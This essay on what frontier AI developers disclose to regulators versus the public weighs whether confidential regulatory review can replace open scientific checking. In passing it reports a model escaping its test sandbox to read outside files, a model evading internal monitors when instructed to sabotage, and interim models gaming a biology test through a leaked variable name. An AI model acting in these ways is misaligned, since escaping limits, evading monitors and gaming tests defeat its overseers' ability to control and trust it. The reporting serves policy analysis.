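# Frontier AI models: disclosure to regulators and disclosure to the public

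## What developers disclose, and to whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) places frontier models at the top of a wider class, foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can serve many different applications. The European Union's AI Act calls foundation models general-purpose AI models. SB 53, a 2025 California law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both from September 2026, are examples of frontier models.

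Frontier model developers publish little about how they build their models. They publish most of this in a system card, a public report on a model's tests and safeguards issued at release. They treat much of the rest as a trade secret, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes steps to protect. Some laws now require developers to give part of this information to a public authority, which must keep it confidential. Two such authorities are the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, and Cal OES, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives confidential reports under SB 53.

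### The seven items

Most of what an outsider might want to know about a frontier model falls under seven headings.

- Architecture is the design of the neural network, including the number and arrangement of its processing layers. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 96 layers.
- Parameter count is the number of adjustable values in the network, which training sets. GPT-3 has 175 billion.
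- Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training took. For a version of GPT-3 with about 3 billion parameters, OpenAI put it at roughly 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 4 × 10^21 operations.
- Training data is the text, images and other material from which the model learned. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix, and Wikipedia made up 3%.
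- Evaluation results are scores on tests of ability or risk. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile of human test takers.
- Safeguards are measures against misuse of the model and against harmful behaviour by the model itself. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.
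- Incidents are events in which a model caused harm or broke out of the limits set for it. While an outside partner was testing Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, it exploited a flaw in its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

Some of these figures can be calculated from others. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). The 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so any reader could estimate that OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/300 of the threshold in SB 53. A developer that wants to hide its training compute therefore also has to hide the parameter count or the number of tokens.

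### Four audiences

The first audience is the public. Public disclosure is information that anyone can read without permission or a promise of secrecy, and system cards are the main example. Developers can change these cards after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a dated change log, which lists, among other changes, corrections to some health-benchmark scores because of a misconfigured test.

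A regulator may receive information that the public does not, which is called regulator-only disclosure here. The EU's AI Act requires developers to give the AI Office technical documentation on request, and the Office must keep what it obtains confidential, including trade secrets (European Commission, *Article 53*). In California, large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). They must also report serious incidents, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, under which citizens can request state documents.

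Article 53 of the Act obliges developers to give businesses that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. A company that puts someone else's model into a recruitment tool, for example, has to know where the model is weak, and may have legal duties it cannot meet without that knowledge. Developers can still protect trade secrets, so a business may learn what a model does badly without learning what data it was trained on.

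The last audience is named outsiders, such as auditors or approved researchers, who have restricted access, meaning that they work with a model under conditions that the developer or a law sets. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 itself, but it also engaged several outside evaluators, including METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Vetted customers also have restricted access to Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, but they use it for their own work and aren't expected to check Anthropic's claims.

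The four audiences see different kinds of information, and one that knows more about one aspect of a model may know less about another. An evaluator who has spent weeks with a model, for example, may know far more about its behaviour than the regulator does, but nothing about its training data.

### Disclosure, documentation and access

Debates about transparency often run together three different things that a developer can do.

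Article 53 requires developers to draw up technical documentation on a model's training, testing and evaluation and to keep it up to date. They must give it to the AI Office on request. Until then, a developer may hold a complete and accurate file that no outsider has read.

Disclosure happens when a developer gives information to a regulator or the public. The risk summaries for Cal OES are disclosure because the developer has to send them on a schedule, whether or not an official asks. A summary gives the recipient less information than the full risk assessment, which contains less than the test data behind it.

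Access means that someone may test the model, and it comes in degrees. An ordinary customer can type in questions and read the answers. An evaluator may get a version of the model without its safeguards, as some of Anthropic's outside evaluators do, and can then measure what the model can do without them. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the parameter values that training produced, anyone with the right hardware can run and alter the model.

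An audience may get a record on request, the information itself or a chance to test the model, and any one of these can exist without the others. An evaluator can put thousands of questions to a model without learning its parameter count, which an official might read in a file without ever running the model. The description of each item should therefore state which audience is involved and which of the three it gets.

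### From published methods to withheld ones

In 2020 OpenAI published many details of how it trained GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. One table gives the number of layers, the width of each layer and the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the parameters) for eight model sizes. Another lists five training datasets with their sizes in tokens and their shares of the mix. OpenAI also disclosed a bug in the filter it had used to remove training text that overlapped with the tests it would later use to score the model. Some overlaps remained, and training the model again would have cost too much. OpenAI analyzed how the overlaps affected the scores, and left out those it trusted least or marked them with an asterisk.

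The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 broke with this practice. OpenAI stated that GPT-4 was a Transformer-style model, the design most language models share, and that it had learned from public and licensed data. Citing competition and safety, it gave no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. One chart in the report compares GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, with OpenAI's prediction from smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Readers can see that the prediction was good, but they cannot work out how much compute GPT-4 took, because the compute axis is scaled so that GPT-4 equals 1.

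Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the secrecy in the week of GPT-4's release, giving competition as the main reason (Kahn, 2023). Of the company's earlier openness, he told The Verge, "Flat out, we were wrong" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). However, OpenAI said in the report that it planned to share more details with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

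The table compares what OpenAI has published about the making of three of its models.

| Item | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers, widths and attention pattern | "Transformer-style" | Nothing in the system card's training section |
| Parameter count | 175 billion | Withheld | Nothing in the system card's training section |
| Training compute | Charted by model size | Withheld | Nothing in the system card's training section |
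| Training data | Five datasets with sizes and shares | Public and licensed data, no sizes | "Diverse datasets"; size ranges and broad types of source in a separate EU summary |

Other developers' documents show the same gaps. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, of which less than one covers training data and process. It describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. For the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, *Behold Mythos!*, in the newsletter The Batch, listed parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November 2026, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found no meaningful differences between the new card's training section and those of earlier cards. More broadly,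 *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found developers most opaque about training data, training compute, and the use and impact of their models after release. The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, though the set of indicators had changed.

Developers publish a great deal about evaluation results, safeguards and incidents, some of it unflattering. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the model before it. OpenAI also reported that Astra is less likely than that model to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. By comparison, the GPT-3 paper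 contained a preliminary discussion of bias and social impact. Developers now disclose less about how a model was made and more about how it behaves, but the information about behaviour comes largely from tests that the developer designed and ran.

Meanwhile, lawmakers began to respond. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 dealt with foundation models, but the US federal government has since rescinded it. The EU AI Act came into force in 2024 and named the AI Office as a recipient of technical documentation. In a June 2025 report requested by California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" and recommended more public information, third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection. That autumn, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk,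 and to send Cal OES summaries of risk from internal use.

The EU law also requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three ranges, and names a single large public dataset, Common Crawl. In 2020, OpenAI had given the size of each dataset and its share of the training mix.

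The details that developers stopped publishing in 2023 are still not public, but the law now lets government officials see some of them, on request or on a schedule. The officials are not allowed to share them with the scientists who used to read them in papers.

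## What open scientific checking is, and the claim that a regulator can replace it

In open scientific checking, any competent person may test a claim and publish the result, and others may respond. An evaluator's tests of a model under a promise of secrecy may be excellent, but they aren't open in this sense, and neither is an official's reading of a confidential file. The substitution claim is that checking by a regulator with confidential access can replace open scientific checking. Checking covers several activities, and a regulator may be well placed for some and badly placed for others.

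### Four kinds of checking

An audit compares a report with the records behind it. A clinical trial guideline reproduced by ACRP, an association of clinical research professionals, defines an audit as a systematic and independent examination of whether people carried out the trial, and recorded, analysed and reported the data, according to the protocol and the rules. According to RQA's *Inspection Conduct*, inspectors of laboratory studies similarly compare raw data with the final report, and leave the scientific design and the interpretation of results to the authorities that receive the data. A report can therefore pass an audit if its numbers are accurate, even if the test that produced them was poor.

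Re-analysis means running the original calculation again on the original data. In the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a US expert committee called this reproducibility and found its rate surprisingly low. Proprietary data and code make it harder. To re-analyze a test of an AI model, a checker needs the model's individual answers and the code that scored them. Such data can reveal flaws that a final score hides. OpenAI found one in the transcripts of a biology test that it is now retiring, in which a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins really bind to a target. The instructions didn't reveal that exactly one candidate was right, but some interim versions of the model worked this out from a software variable whose name included "single_true".

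Repeating a test to produce new data on the same question, which the committee called replicability, requires access to the model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, put its own virology questions to a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and measured a score of 57.8%, excluding questions the model refused. A repeated test may give a different result even if nobody made a mistake. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reported that Astra scored 63%, or 99% with a new harness (the software that connects a model to a test), according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

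The fourth kind is criticism of a method or its assumptions. A critic asks whether a test measures what the developer thinks it measures, and whether the pass mark is set at the right level. The critic needs to know the method and the reasons for it, but often doesn't need data or access to the model.

| Kind of checking | Items it suits | What the checker needs | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
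| Auditing a record | All seven | The developer's logs and files, to compare with its statements | None |
| Re-analysing data | Evaluation results, safeguards, incidents, training data | Individual answers, event logs or data samples, and the code for the analysis | None |
| Repeating a test | Evaluation results, safeguards | Questions, settings and scoring rule | Customer access for many benchmarks; a version without safeguards for dangerous abilities |
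| Criticising a method | Mainly evaluation results, safeguards and incidents, and the way a developer counts training compute | A description of the method and the reasons for it | None |

A developer's records show a model's architecture and parameter count, so an audit is usually enough to establish both. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can count the parameters.

### Three claims to check

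A benchmark score seems like the easiest claim to check. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model tries to build an attack, and a grader verifies up to 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A model that reaches the last step in any of five attempts earns full credit for that flaw.

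An auditor could compare this score with the logs, and other testers with suitable access could run the benchmark again. Even if they all confirmed the 100%, it could still mislead, because Astra may have learned about old flaws during training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw being tested, recalled a different one from 2024 and broke in through that. OpenAI disclosed this and built a second version of the benchmark from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. That version is internal, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI's account of the results.

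Public tests also let developers send corrections to researchers. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, another security benchmark, could not accurately identify the cause of a flaw. It improved the grading and reported the change to the benchmark's maintainer.

The claim that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon is much harder to check. OpenAI makes a narrower claim about Astra, that it falls short of the company's "Critical" level in biology and chemistry. A model at that level could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI does treat Astra as "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help with known threats. The evidence that Astra falls short of "Critical" comes from four tests of biological prediction, and Astra did not reach the threshold in any of them.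 In one, where the model predicts how single changes to a human protein called SHP2 affect its function, Astra's best score was 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60.

An auditor could confirm the 0.40 figure. Repeating the test requires laboratory data that OpenAI's collaborators have not published and, ideally, the "helpful-only" version of Astra, which does not refuse dangerous requests. The public has neither. But the most important questions are about the method. OpenAI describes SHP2 as a proxy, since predicting how this protein behaves is not itself a threat, and it set the threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. A biologist might reject the proxy or the threshold without needing to use the model.

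OpenAI also describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompts or further training might draw out more. Failed attempts therefore can't prove that the model lacks a capability, since a single outsider with a better method could still show that it has it. This favours having many checkers with different ideas, but a developer would want to avoid giving many strangers a model without safeguards.

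By contrast, a regulator with a developer's logs can check a training compute figure better than outside scientists can, however many of them try. The Astra system card gives no figure, but suppose a developer states that it used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53. An official could compare this with records of how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. Outsiders would need the parameter count and the number of training tokens to estimate the figure, and repeating the training would cost too much for almost anyone. Critics could still ask whether the developer counted abandoned runs or the computing used to produce synthetic data.

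### Merton's norms and Longino's conditions

Science relies on openness for more than convenience. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that scientists consider binding. One, universalism, means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Another, disinterestedness, comes from institutional control in Merton's account and doesn't require scientists to be unusually virtuous.

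The third norm is common ownership, which Merton called "communism". Findings belong to the community, and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. He wrote that "secrecy is the antithesis of this norm". The fourth norm, organised scepticism, requires scientists to suspend judgement and test beliefs against evidence and logic, including beliefs that other institutions would rather protect.

Merton knew that common ownership conflicts with private property in technology. He quoted an 1897 US court decision under which someone who invents something "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". A developer that keeps its architecture secret can appeal to the same principle. But when a developer states that a model is safe, it is making a claim to knowledge that it wants others to believe, and Merton's norms apply to that claim like any other.

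He also proposed a reason that fraud is rare in science. He found no satisfactory evidence that scientists are more honest than other people, and pointed instead to the scrutiny of fellow experts, who can verify results. Where that scrutiny fails, he expected experts to abuse their authority, because lay people often can't tell genuine claims from spurious ones. Most customers of a frontier developer are lay people in this sense.

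In practice, science falls short of the norms. Scientists repeat only some results and accept many on trust, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002). Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism stood for 12 years before critics debunked it. Publication makes checking possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it, so a fair comparison is between the regulator and science as it actually works, including its delays.

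Merton's norms describe how scientists should behave. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, asked what makes their criticism effective. Data alone never settle which theory is right, she argued, because people need background assumptions to see what the data are evidence for. An individual may not notice such an assumption, and a whole community may share it. Criticism from other points of view can expose it, if the community meets four conditions:

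- It has publicly recognised forums for criticism of evidence, methods and assumptions. Lee and Schunn give journals and conferences as examples.
- It takes up criticism, so that its beliefs change over time in response.
- It has publicly recognised standards, by which anyone may evaluate a claim, including people outside the community.
- It grants equality of intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from critical dialogue and not from political or economic power. Philosophers call this equality "tempered", since it doesn't give every person the same authority on every subject.

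A confidential review has trouble meeting several of these conditions. A regulator can publish its standards and make a developer respond to criticism, but the review itself is not a public forum and excludes most of the people who might object. The fourth condition raises a deeper problem because, on Longino's view as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, no higher authority can decide between basic assumptions. A regulator's own assumptions need criticism as much as the developer's do.

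More communication among scientists may not always improve the result. In mathematical models by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, scientific communities were more likely to agree on the correct hypothesis, though more slowly, when each member heard from only two neighbours than when everyone heard from everyone. Later work showed that the effect disappears when the community is larger or one hypothesis is clearly better. Even Zollman's sparse networks contain many inquirers who all share their results, so they offer little support for relying on a single confidential reader.

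### Regulatory science

Regulators also judge scientific evidence, but under different conditions. In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, Sheila Jasanoff (1993) contrasted "regulatory science", which governments use to make rules and decisions, with the "research science" of universities. According to Nerlich (2014), she had introduced the label "regulatory science" in a 1990 book, *The Fifth Branch*.

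Research science aims at original and significant truths and produces published papers. Researchers answer to their peers and have no fixed deadline, so they can wait for more data. Regulatory science looks for truths relevant to policy and produces studies and data analyses that often remain unpublished. Regulators work under legal deadlines and political pressure, and they answer to legislators, courts and the media. Regulatory studies must follow approved protocols and meet legal tests of sufficient evidence. Jasanoff called the two categories ideal types because real science seldom fits neatly into either.

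Two of her cases show the difference in practice. In the first, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked an expert panel about sulfites, which prevent food from discolouring but can cause severe reactions in some people. The panel's draft report recommended warning labels. After hearing from consumer groups, the food industry and scientists at a public meeting, the panel decided that labels would not protect sensitive people everywhere and recommended instead that the FDA ban sulfites in some foods, such as fresh produce on salad bars. The FDA did so and met no serious opposition.

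The second case was the sweetener aspartame. A board of three scientists concluded that only further tests could determine whether it caused brain tumours. The FDA overrode the board and approved some uses without waiting for those tests. Unlike scientists, an agency with an application before it can't leave a question open until the evidence improves.

The sulfite panel worked for a regulator but still met much of what Longino asks for, because it had a public forum and took up the criticism it heard there. Regulatory science can therefore be done in public. The claim that a regulator can replace open checking concerns regulators who check in confidence, since one that publishes its evidence and invites objections is already doing something close to open checking.

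### How OpenAI counted Astra's refusals

A scoring decision in the Astra system card shows how open criticism works. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, so when Astra refuses a question in a test of dangerous knowledge, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered. OpenAI counts these refusals as successes, along with "safe completions" that don't fully answer the question, to get an upper bound on the model's ability.

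The decision matters most in a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain from laboratory work. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and its threshold, based on experts' answers, is 80%. Astra's original score was 63.33% (38 questions), and its adjusted score was 90% (54 questions).

SecureBio follows a third rule in its own tests, which is to exclude refused questions. The table applies all three rules to the four tests that OpenAI used for its "High" level. The figures that exclude refusals are calculated from OpenAI's other two scores, assuming that refusals scored zero in the original score.

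| Test | Threshold | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

The way refusals are counted changes the verdict only on the tacit-knowledge test, where Astra passes the threshold if refusals count as successes or are excluded, and misses it if they count as failures. OpenAI's choice is cautious, and SecureBio's rule would have led to the same four verdicts. However, the adjusted score becomes less informative as refusals increase, and a model that refused all 60 questions would score 100%. A critic could ask why OpenAI did not report helpful-only scores on these four tests, as it did on most of its tests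 for the "Critical" level.

Several people examined the choice. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores are probably artifacts of the adjustment. The writer says they lack the expertise to judge the choice of biology tests, but this argument depends only on the scoring rule and OpenAI's remark that the jumps came mostly from safety training.

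Martino Lena (2026) raised a different objection in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. Counting refusals as successes reflects a preference for overestimating a model's ability over failing to detect it, and Martino Lena found nothing in the system card that distinguishes this preference from a technical decision. The article calls the choice defensible but argues that outsiders can contest such judgement calls only if they can see them and recognise them as judgement calls. It proposes a public taxonomy to help them do so.

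These critics could do their work because OpenAI published the rule and both scores. If it had published only the 90% score, readers might have mistaken a change in refusals for a large increase in dangerous knowledge. But OpenAI hasn't published the 60 questions, and outsiders can't check the accuracy of the automated probes it uses to identify refusals. A regulator with the full transcripts could, so in this case confidential and open checking would find different faults.

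### The five premises

The case for regulator-only disclosure depends on five premises:

- Harm: publication does damage that confidentiality avoids.
- Receipt: the regulator gets what a checker needs.
- Competence: the regulator can check it.
- Independence: the regulator has reason to look hard and freedom to report what it finds.
- Reach: the findings get to those who rely on the claims, in a form that others can correct.

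The substitution claim fails if any one of receipt, competence, independence or reach is missing. Suppose that OpenAI had sent its tacit-knowledge results to a regulator in confidence. If the file held only the adjusted score, the regulator could not tell how much of it came from refusals. If the file was complete but no one on the staff understood such tests, no one would examine the rule. A capable official might notice the problem but keep quiet because the agency depended on the developer's goodwill or the law forbade disclosure. If the official persuaded OpenAI to change the rule but told no one else, other developers might keep using it, and biologists who disagreed with the official could not object.

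The most demanding part of reach is that others must be able to correct the findings. If the public is told that a model has passed a review but is not given the evidence and reasoning, people can only believe the verdict or not. A regulator's mistake would then be as hard to find as a developer's.

A regulator may be able to replace open scientific checking for some items but not for others. With access to training logs, it could replace outside scientists in verifying a compute figure, if it also published the result and its method. It would find it much harder to replace them in judging whether SHP2 is a good proxy for pathogen design, because its reviewers might all share the same mistaken assumption. The weaker claim that confidential review is a useful addition to open checking doesn't require the regulator to match the scientific community.

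If publishing information would cause harm, that is a reason to withhold it from the public, but it doesn't show that anyone besides the developer has checked it. A government might reasonably keep a dangerous test secret even though it had too few experts to examine the results. It would then avoid the harm of publication but accept the harm of losing outside checks, and it should treat the developer's claim as unchecked.

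The harm from publication also varies within a single test. Publishing the 60 tacit-knowledge questions could help an attacker, because they deal with obstacles to making a biological weapon. It could also ruin the test, since later models might learn the answers in training. Publishing the rule for counting refusals carries neither risk.

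## Reasons for keeping model details from the public

The harm premise is that publishing details of a model does damage, and that a regulator can receive the same details without causing that damage. Most of the debate concerns the first claim, for which people give five main reasons.

| Reason | Items it covers | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Architecture, parameter count, training compute, training data | The developer |
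| Theft and security | Training data and safeguards; according to Google, also training compute and architecture | The developer and its users, and the public if a thief gets a dangerous model |
| Help to people who would misuse a model | Evaluation results, safeguards, incidents | The public |
| Gaming of tests | Evaluation results, including tests of safeguards | Anyone who relies on the scores |
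| Loss of candour | Incidents and unflattering evaluation results | Anyone who could learn from the reports |

Disclosing model details may hurt the developer but benefit the public. For example, a company that learns a rival's training method may sell a similar model for less. Other disclosures may harm the public, since someone who learns how to get round a safeguard may hurt people who have never used the model.

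### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers on their openness since 2023. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company published a specific piece of information. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

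The average score was 40.69. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Companies did worst on resources, averaging 9.2 points out of 34. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of these points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before falling in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the Index, since the team kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and added four companies that all scored below the average. But some companies did stop publishing information. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 1.2 trillion tokens of training data and 6 × 10^23 operations, but it disclosed neither figure in 2025. Participation also fell. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, 30%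 of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. The team does not appear to have released a 2026 edition. The paper by Wan and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 is the 2025 Index.

Some companies explained why they didn't answer. For 27 indicators, Anthropic gave the same reply, that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged for 33 indicators that it did not publish the information. Google was more specific in its answers about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appear in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*:

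- Training data: a detailed list of sources could help attackers poison the data, which means planting material that makes the model misbehave.
- Training compute: exact figures, combined with the parameter count and other details, could reveal trade secrets and help outsiders reverse-engineer the model, which might expose security weaknesses.
- Cost: the figure could reveal Google's research investments and product plans to competitors.
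- Energy, carbon and water: the industry has no standard way to measure them for a single model.

Google gives reasons for only some of what it withholds. On the size of its training data, the mix of languages and the length of the training run, it wrote only "We do not disclose this." One company that declined to take part told the Index team that it was not an AI developer, and another said that its staff were too busy, but neither cited harm from publication as a reason.

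### Trade secrets

Developers spend heavily on experiments, many of which fail. A competitor that learns which design worked can skip the failures, and companies may invest less if rivals can copy the results. Google is also right that outsiders can combine figures, since anyone who knows two of the three totals (compute, parameters and tokens) can estimate the third.

A training compute figure alone reveals much less than the model's parameter and token counts. If a developer publishes only that it used 10^26 operations, the model could have 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, or 200 billion parameters and 83 trillion tokens. A competitor could narrow the range by using published research on the most efficient ratio of parameters to tokens, but it can already do that with outside estimates of the compute. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) argues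 that companies know their compute figures and could publish them right away. Bommasani and colleagues recommend the more general test of whether competitors already know the information. If they do, the developer loses little or nothing by publishing it.

IBM shows that a company can publish far more and stay in business. It earned all 34 points on resources and disclosed that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million, including $2 million for the final training run. Writer, which also sells to businesses, published its compute and costs too. But these companies are weak evidence about frontier developers. Their customers want assurances about training data, and few rivals would copy a $10 million model to get ahead. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models that probably took the most compute.

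Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold a detailed architecture or the exact recipe of a data mix from the public, but a poor reason to withhold a single compute figure. It is no reason to withhold any of these from a regulator that can keep them confidential. Copyright lawsuits also give companies a motive to be vague about training data, but that motive is separate from protecting a valuable method.

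### Theft and security

A thief who knows how a company guards its model weights can look for weaknesses in the security. If the thief steals the weights, the company loses its investment, and whoever gets them can remove the model's safeguards.

Yet eight of the 13 companies in the Index described their measures against theft in enough detail to earn the point, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosing this much does little or no harm to security. They also cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their model weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. Some companies first disclosed their measures in response to the Index's request, which means they had been withholding information that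 they later judged safe to publish.

Google's worry about poisoned data is more specific. A full list of sources would help an attacker because it might reveal a small, easily altered site that the developer trusts. Attackers already know that developers train on web pages, and Google publishes the name of its crawler (the program that collects pages) and explains how websites can opt out. Even without the list, anyone can put up a harmful page and hope that the crawler finds it. The risk of poisoning is a good reason to withhold the list, but it doesn't explain why the total number of tokens or the share of each language should be secret.

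Computer security specialists have long distrusted systems that are safe only as long as nobody knows how they work. Bommasani and colleagues expect such "security through obscurity" to fail for AI too. They would publish general information about risks but withhold details of a specific flaw until the companies that can fix it have been notified.

### Help to people who would misuse a model

The risk of misuse is the most serious of the five reasons, because the victims have no say in what a developer publishes. A transcript in which a model without safeguards solves a weapon design problem could help someone who intends harm. So could an exact account of which requests a safeguard misses, or of how a user got past it in a real incident.

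Defenders also read what developers publish. Anthropic issues Threat Intelligence Reports on cases of misuse it has stopped, so that governments, security teams and other developers can recognise similar ones. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) describe several cases from the September 2026 report, including a domestic surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali, and ask which information companies should publish, for whom, and what decisions it should inform. A report can describe what someone attempted and who might be at risk without giving the steps needed to repeat it.

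The case for permanent secrecy is strong for details such as a method for making a pathogen more dangerous. Publishing software flaws after a delay works because companies can fix them in the meantime, but this kind of method has no such fix, so publishing it would still be unsafe after 90 days or two years.

### Reporting tests before and after safeguards

To separate dangerous details from the rest, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers test each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. The first test measures what the model can do when it refuses nothing, which approximates the worst case if someone bypasses the safeguards or steals the weights. The second measures how reliably the released version refuses dangerous requests.

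Researchers tried the idea on four models from 2024. Since they had no access to versions without safeguards, they estimated the models' ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. They then rewrote questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
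|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 45% | 10–15% |

If 60% accuracy is too dangerous, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 might be safe as long as OpenAI keeps control of the weights. The other two might be safe even with published weights. If the limit is 80%, all four models might be safe to release, although GPT-4o's safeguards would still be too weak for a more capable successor. The exercise illustrates the method, but its 39 requests are too few to establish how safe these models were.

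Under the proposal, the public would learn at least whether a model crossed each danger threshold. Where publishing the full methods and results would be risky, government safety institutes would receive them and write public summaries. The institutes would also get access to a version of the model without safeguards.

One objection is that a single convincing argument should be enough, so a developer whose model can't help with weapons doesn't need to test its refusals. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing refusals shows whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable model. Another objection is that a version without safeguards would be worth stealing. They accept this risk and propose to manage it with strict security and limited access.

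The bigger weakness is that the public would be guaranteed very little information. In the chemistry example, the verdict on two models depends on whether the limit is 60% or 80%, and a reader who knows only that a model "passed" can't object to the limit. If OpenAI had published only this minimum for GPT-6 Astra, readers would not have known how it counted refusals, and that method decided the result on tacit knowledge. Developers could publish their thresholds, scoring rules and overall scores, and send only the dangerous questions and answers to government.

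### Gaming of tests

A published test becomes less useful once models have been trained on its answers, and a developer can also train a model for the particular skills that a well-known test measures. None of the 13 companies in the Index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell how much of a score comes from memorized answers.

A developer may still have access to a test that is kept from the public, and it has the most to gain from a high score. Bommasani and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 results on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, as a sign that such assessments need clearer norms. Most of the problems were secret, but OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to a large share of them. Many people learned this only after OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch kept some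 problems from OpenAI as a check, but a fully independent test would keep all of them from the developer.

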